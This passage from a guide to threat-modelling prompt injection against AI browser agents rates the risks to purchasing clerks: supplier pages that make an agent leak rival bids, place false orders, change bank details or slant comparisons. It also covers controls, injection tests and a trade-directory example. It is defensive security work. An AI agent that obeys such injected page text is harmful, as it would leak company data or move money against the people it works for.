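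The team also rates the other steps high, because nothing yet stops the agent from opening the accounts or sending data out. For the slanted comparison, the last step is the clerk relying on it. That step doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, so the team rates it by how likely the clerk is to miss the slant.

| Harm | Model follows the text | Agent reaches the account | Last step | Calculation | Risk |
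|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival bids leak | 3 | 3 | Data leaves: 3 | min(3, 3, 3) × 3 | 9 |
| False order or changed bank details | 3 | 3 | Agent makes the change: 3 | min(3, 3, 3) × 3 | 9 |
| Slanted comparison | 3 | Not needed | Clerk relies on it: 3 | min(3, 3) × 2 | 6 |

The entry also has to state the assumptions behind its likelihood estimate. If each of the four clerks makes ten comparisons a week, with three pages in each, their agents open 5,520 pages over a 46-week year. Khodayari and colleagues found injected text on about one page in 124,000, and at that rate the agents would open such a page about once in 22 years. But that count was a lower bound, and a supplier that wants its rivals' bids has more reason to inject text than the owner of a random web page.

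The ratings therefore assume that one of the suppliers has decided to attack. Readers who find this too pessimistic can challenge that assumption. They can't do the same with the weak entry, because its "high" rating has no stated assumption behind it.

### Controls and what each leaves open

The team begins with what Microsoft calls "never do" boundaries. The agent must never open company accounts, send messages or accept a supplier's terms. The team then chooses controls to enforce these boundaries as far as it can.

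| Control | Purpose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks use the AI browser only for public pages, and use a second browser with no agent for mail and ordering | Prevent | Slanted comparisons, and leaks of whatever a clerk types into the request |
| The AI browser blocks the mail, ordering and single sign-on sites | Prevent | Redirects to those sites, if the block checks only the first address |
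| The ordering system requires a security key for changes to bank details | Prevent | Orders within the clerk's limit, and clerks who touch the key without reading |
| Clerks check prices and terms against written quotations before ordering | Prevent | Biased wording and missing drawbacks |
| The company logs the agent's steps and page text, with an alert for any request to a blocked site | Detect | Attacks that never involve a blocked site |

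These controls don't fully enforce the ban on messages, because the agent can still submit a form on a supplier's public website. The entry has to include this gap, or a reader may assume that the boundary is secure.

Because the AI browser no longer has a company session, a hostile page can't use the ordinary route into mail. The only other route the team can think of is a browser flaw that would let the page take over the clerk's computer. Exploiting such a flaw takes high skill, one grade above the supplier's capability, so the fit is moderate. The company installs browser updates within a week, so the chance of success is low. The moderate fit and low chance of success give a low likelihood of reaching either account. This rating depends on the vendor releasing patches promptly, which not every AI browser vendor does.

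Checking quotations catches wrong prices but not a flattering description, so the team lowers the clerk's reliance on a slanted comparison only to moderate.

| Harm | Model follows the text | Agent reaches the account | Last step | Calculation | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival bids leak | 3 | 1 | Data leaves: 3 | min(3, 1, 3) × 3 | 3 |
| False order or changed bank details | 3 | 1 | Agent makes the change: 3 | min(3, 1, 3) × 3 | 3 |
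| Slanted comparison | 3 | Not needed | Clerk relies on it: 2 | min(3, 2) × 2 | 4 |

The highest rating falls from 9 to 4, and it now belongs to the slanted comparison. The team still lists the leak and the false order first, because their impact is greater.

If the company had instead kept the agent signed in and had it ask the clerk before opening mail, the route would still exist. Once the model is following the attacker's text, getting the agent to open an inbox takes little extra skill, so the fit would be high. Even if the confirmation made success unlikely, a high fit and a low chance of success give a moderate likelihood, so the risk of leaked bids would be 2 × 3 = 6. In this method, removing a route can therefore lower the rating further than making it less likely to work.

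The weak entry's filter has the same limit. Even if it made the chance of success low, the likelihood of the model following the text would fall only to moderate. The leak and the false order would then each score 2 × 3 = 6, and the slanted comparison 2 × 2 = 4.

Google Chrome (2026), in guidance for people who build agents, suggests scanning the page and the tool descriptions before the agent uses any tool, and then scanning what each tool returns. These scans happen inside the product, so a company that bought its AI browser may have no way to add them.

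### Detection and response

Using two browsers also makes an attack easier to notice. The AI browser has no legitimate reason to request the company's mail site, so even one blocked request is a warning. If the clerk were signed in to mail in the same browser, that request would look like ordinary work.

The entry names who acts on an alert and what they do first:

- The security officer on duty turns off the agent for all four clerks and saves the page text and the agent's steps.
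- The purchasing manager holds any order or change of bank details made since the clerk opened the page.
- The security team finds out who else opened the page and what their agents did.

To investigate a suspected injection, AWS recommends examining the model's inputs and outputs and using the timestamps to look for coordinated attempts. An employer may not have these records, because the model runs on the vendor's servers. The team should find out before an incident whether the vendor will provide them, and how quickly.

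### Testing the controls

The team tests access without any injected text. In the AI browser, a tester directly asks the agent to open a dummy mailbox and place a dummy order. If the agent can't do these things when the user asks, text on a web page can't make it do them by the same route. If the agent declines, that doesn't count as a pass, and the tester types the mail site's address into the AI browser by hand to see whether the block works.

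The tester then has the agent open a company-owned page that redirects to the mail site. The test passes only if the block stops the redirect and the alert reaches the officer on duty.

Testing for slanted comparisons requires inserting text into pages, which the team can do with Chen and colleagues' tool for altering pages as they load. Testers can independently vary the text, how it is hidden and where it appears on the page to find out which of these matters. The tool also logs any contact the agent makes with a tracking address, but that log would not reveal a biased recommendation, so testers have to compare the agent's answers with and without the inserted text.

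The team also tests the clerks' check. The clerks get 20 comparisons, ten of them slanted, along with the suppliers' quotations. The team decides in advance that the rating of 2 for the last step stands if the clerks catch at least five of the ten. If they catch fewer, the rating goes back to 3 and the risk returns to 3 × 2 = 6. The team uses these results for the measured rating in NIST's form, which may differ from the expected one.

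### Residual risk, acceptance and review

| Field | The clerk's entry |
|---|---|
| Residual risk | Slanted comparisons, rated 4. Leaked bids and false orders, rated 3 each. Suppliers may also learn anything a clerk types into a request, such as a budget. |
| Benefit | The AI browser saves each clerk about two hours a week, or 368 hours a year for all four. |
| Accepted by | The head of purchasing, until 1 June 2027. |
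| Owner of the controls | The manager of employees' computers and browsers. |
| Events that force a review | A new model, tool or sign-in feature in the browser; a new company account or type of task; a published attack on the product, or on one of its fixes; browser patches more than two weeks late; a failed test; an alert. |

The head of purchasing accepts the risk because the purchasing department would suffer the loss and could stop using the AI browser. A security manager who signed alone would be accepting the risk on another department's behalf. AWS similarly recommends that the people closest to an application own its threat model, with support from the security team.

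The entry includes the benefit because nobody can sensibly accept a risk without knowing what the company gets in return. One possible response in NIST's form is to avoid the risk, which here would mean the clerks go back to comparing the pages themselves. If the AI browser saved only ten minutes a week, that would probably be the better choice.

AWS recommends a review after events such as new threat intelligence or features that significantly change data flows, logins or logging. A vendor may release new versions of an AI browser every week or two, and few teams could review the whole entry that often. The team can automate the access test and run it on every release, then review the rest of the entry only when the test fails or the release notes mention one of the listed changes. The acceptance also has an end date, in case the vendor makes an unannounced change.

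### A shorter entry for a site owner

Suppose the clerk finds suppliers through an online trade directory, also invented. Suppliers write their own listings, buyers post reviews, and an outside company supplies the ads. The directory offers search and enquiry tools to visitors' agents through WebMCP, the proposed standard that Google is trying out in Chrome.

| Field | The directory's entry |
|---|---|
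| Scope and position | Site owner. Covers listings, reviews, advertisements and the tools for agents. The owner can't see what visitors' agents do elsewhere. |
| Who can write | Suppliers, reviewers and advertisers. |
| Attack path | Someone posts text, the directory publishes it, and a visitor's agent reads it and acts in the visitor's other accounts. |
| Impact | High for visitors. For the directory, complaints and lost trust. |
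| Likelihood | Not yet rated. Staff will search existing posts for injected text first. |
| Controls | Remove text that human visitors can't see; keep advertisements in separate frames; label tools that return other people's text; have agents ask before sending enquiries. |
| Detection and response | Visitors can report a post. Moderators save a copy, remove it and check the author's other posts. |
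| Test | On a private copy of the site, staff post harmless instructions as a supplier, a reviewer and an advertiser, then check the published page and what the tools return. |
| Residual risk | Visible text that reads like an ordinary review. The head of moderation accepts this. |
| Review | A new place to post, a new advertising company, a new tool or a change to WebMCP. |

The directory's owner can't list the accounts an agent could reach, because they belong to visitors. In a Microsoft presentation, *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, Huang (2025) assumes that agents can inherit a user's identity from the browser, hold payment details and see several websites. The owner should therefore assume that a visitor's agent could do serious damage, and focus on what the directory publishes.

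Removing invisible text would address much of the prompt injection researchers have found on the web, although visible comments can also contain instructions. Advertisements should be in separate frames so that browsers can distinguish them from the directory's own text.

Google Chrome's separate guidance for site owners (2026) describes three labels for WebMCP tools. One marks a tool's output as untrusted, another marks tools that only read data, and a third marks actions with serious consequences, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. A tool that fetches reviews should have the first two labels. If it had only the read-only label, an agent might treat it as harmless, even though a review can contain an attacker's instructions. The tool that sends enquiries should have the third label.

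The labels are signals, so their effect depends on what the agent's developer does with them. They also apply only to tools, so an agent that opens the review page in the ordinary way reads the same reviews without any label.
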